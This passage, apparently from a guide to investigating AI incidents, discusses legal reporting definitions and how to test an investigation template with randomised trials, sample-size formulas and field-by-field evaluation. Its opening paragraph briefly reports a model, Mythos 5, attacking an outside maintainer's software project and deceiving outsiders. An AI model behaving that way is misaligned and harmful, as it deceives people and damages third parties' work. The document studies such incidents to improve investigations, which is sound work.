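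Legal definitions also leave out cases that investigators could learn from. SB 53 would probably not have required a report of Mythos 5's attack on an outside maintainer's software project, because nobody was physically injured and the model aimed its deception at outsiders instead of its developer's controls. A company that investigated only reportable incidents would therefore have missed this case.

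It is sensible for a company to keep its investigation template separate from the legal form. Investigators work from a template designed for analysis, and somebody copies the required facts from it into the form. If investigators use the legal form as their template, they will tend to stop when it is complete. Adding every legal field to the investigation template would make them spend time on questions that only the company's lawyers need to answer.

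### Testing a framework in one's own team

A team can find out whether its template improves conclusions with a small randomised trial:

1. Collect closed cases with well-established answers, and remove the findings from the files.
2. Choose one main measure of success in advance, such as the average error in the probabilities.
3. Randomly assign analysts, or the cases each analyst sees, to the template or to a blank page.
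4. Give everyone the same files and the same time limit, and record how long they take.
5. Have someone score the answers without knowing who used the template.
6. Drop or rewrite the fields that changed no conclusion.

Obscure cases are better than famous ones, which analysts may remember, and nobody should judge a case they once worked on. A short pilot will show whether the difficulty is right. If unaided analysts solve 95% of the cases, even an excellent template can barely improve the results. Cases with firm answers are probably simpler than the ones investigators never resolve, so a template might help more, or less, on unresolved cases than on these.

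Recording how long each analysis takes allows a fairer comparison. Suppose the template reduces the average error from 24 points to 21 but lengthens the work from two hours to four. The team could have used the extra two hours to have a second analyst work independently without the template, then averaged the two answers. It may be more useful, then, to compare one analyst using the template with two working without it. A larger team could add these unaided pairs to the trial as a third group.

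#### Scoring without knowing who used the template

Blind scoring is easy if every analyst ends by dividing 100% among the same list of causes, because a spreadsheet can then calculate the errors without a judge who might be biased. Full reports are harder to score blind because scorers can recognize a template from its headings and stock phrases. Someone outside the trial should copy each conclusion into a common format before the scorers see it.

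In a 2009 lecture, Heuer objected to judging ACH by its accuracy, partly because a sound probability estimate can be followed by an unlucky outcome. An analyst who gives 70% to the wrong cause may still have reasoned well from the evidence. Heuer preferred to judge the quality of the analysis. But luck matters less over many cases, and quality ratings have their own problems. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind US agencies' use of these ratings: that raters can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. Its two experiments found practical limits on how reliably raters could apply the standards, which casts doubt on the first assumption. A team with known answers should therefore use accuracy as its main measure and treat ratings as extra information.

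#### How many analysts it takes

The number of analysts needed depends on how large an improvement the team wants to detect. Researchers usually express this as an effect size, d, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If analysts' errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, a d of 0.45 means that the template reduces the average error by 4.5 points. That would move a typical analyst from the middle of the unaided group to about its 67th percentile.

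For two separate groups, the usual approximation is:

analysts per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the template has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which is called its power.

| Effect size | Analysts in each of two groups | Analysts if each works both ways (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
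| 0.3 | 175 | 88 |
| 0.45 | 78 | about 40 |
| 0.8 | 25 | about 14 |

The experiment that Dhami and colleagues analysed had 25 analysts per group. A trial of that size has only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect of 0.45 standard deviations, so it will usually miss a worthwhile improvement. A difference must reach about 0.57 standard deviations to count as significant, so if the true effect is 0.45, every significant result in the template's favour will exaggerate it. A team should always report the confidence interval, which shows how large a benefit the trial could have missed.

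*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* reported an effect of 1.37, large enough to detect with about 10 people per group, but the study did not measure accuracy. StatHand, an app that helps psychology students choose a statistical test by asking a series of questions about their study, may be a closer guide. Students randomly assigned to the app chose correctly more often than students given a textbook or a paper decision tree, with effects of 0.50 to 0.64. Each of those tasks had a correct answer and a known way to reach it, so an incident template may well have a smaller effect.

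#### Using the same people twice

The right-hand column of the table is lower because each analyst works on some cases with the template and others without it. Able analysts tend to score well both ways, so comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation between them. The approximation becomes:

analysts in total = 15.7 × (1 − r) / d²

Here r is the correlation between an analyst's scores in the two conditions. For an effect of 0.45, the trial needs about 39 people if r is 0.5, or about 40 after a small correction. If r is 0.2, it needs 62.

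However, analysts who have used a template to look for a second explanation may keep looking for one when they work without it, which would make the template seem less useful than it is. Half of the analysts should therefore start with the template and half without it. The team can then check whether those who started with the template do better unaided work than those who didn't. For each case, some analysts should also use the template while others work without it, so that neither condition gets the easier cases.

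Few AI teams have 40 analysts, but a smaller team can have each person judge more cases. If the template raises the share of causes identified correctly from 60% to 75%, detecting the improvement takes roughly 150 independent judgements in each condition. Eight analysts could produce 160 in each by judging 40 short cases apiece. Their judgements would not be fully independent, since each analyst would make 40 of them and several analysts would judge each case, so the actual statistical power would differ. The result would also mainly describe those eight people. Several companies could get a more general answer by running the same trial and pooling their results.

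### Dropping fields that change nothing

A trial of a whole template doesn't show which fields helped. To test each field, analysts can record their probabilities and recommended action before and after completing it. The team then counts how often the field changed which cause analysts considered most likely, moved a probability by more than, say, 10 points, or changed the recommended action. On closed cases, the team can also check whether these changes brought analysts closer to the right answer, since a field can change judgments often and still make them worse.

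Writing down probabilities after every field would itself be tedious, and might make people think harder than usual. The team could test only two or three suspect fields at a time, or leave a field out of a random half of the forms and compare the conclusions.

A field that changes nothing in 30 cases could still matter in up to about 10% of cases. Those 30 cases may be reason enough to drop a field about the colour of the user interface, but not one that prompts people to check whether anyone has edited the logs, because a rare case of editing could overturn the whole investigation. The decision depends on how long the field takes to fill in and how much a changed conclusion matters. If a field takes five minutes and changes one conclusion in 100, a team that handles 400 incidents a year will spend about 33 hours on it and change four conclusions, or roughly eight hours for each. That time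 is well spent if the conclusion decides whether a company withdraws a dangerous model, but wasted if it moves a minor incident from one category to another.

Some fields fail only because they are unclearly worded, so the team should try clarifying a field's definition, as MIT did with its coding instructions, before deleting the field. It should also ask analysts what information they relied on that the framework had no field for, such as the base rate of each kind of failure.

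People may resist dropping a field from a framework even when data clearly show that it does not help. At a National Academies workshop, Susan Brandon described how the US Department of Defense stopped using voice stress analysis technologies because data showed that they did not work. Users had thought the technologies useful and looked for replacements. Another speaker concluded that a careful National Research Council study of polygraphs had essentially no effect on how often agencies used them to screen staff.

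Before removing a field, a team should find out what people use it for. If managers use a "risk score" to decide which incidents to read first, deleting it will leave them without a way to choose, and someone will soon invent another score. The team could replace it with something it has tested, such as severity ratings from two reviewers working separately. It should also give each new field a trial period and remove it at the end unless someone can show a conclusion that it changed. Otherwise templates tend to keep growing, because teams add a field after every embarrassing incident and never remove any.
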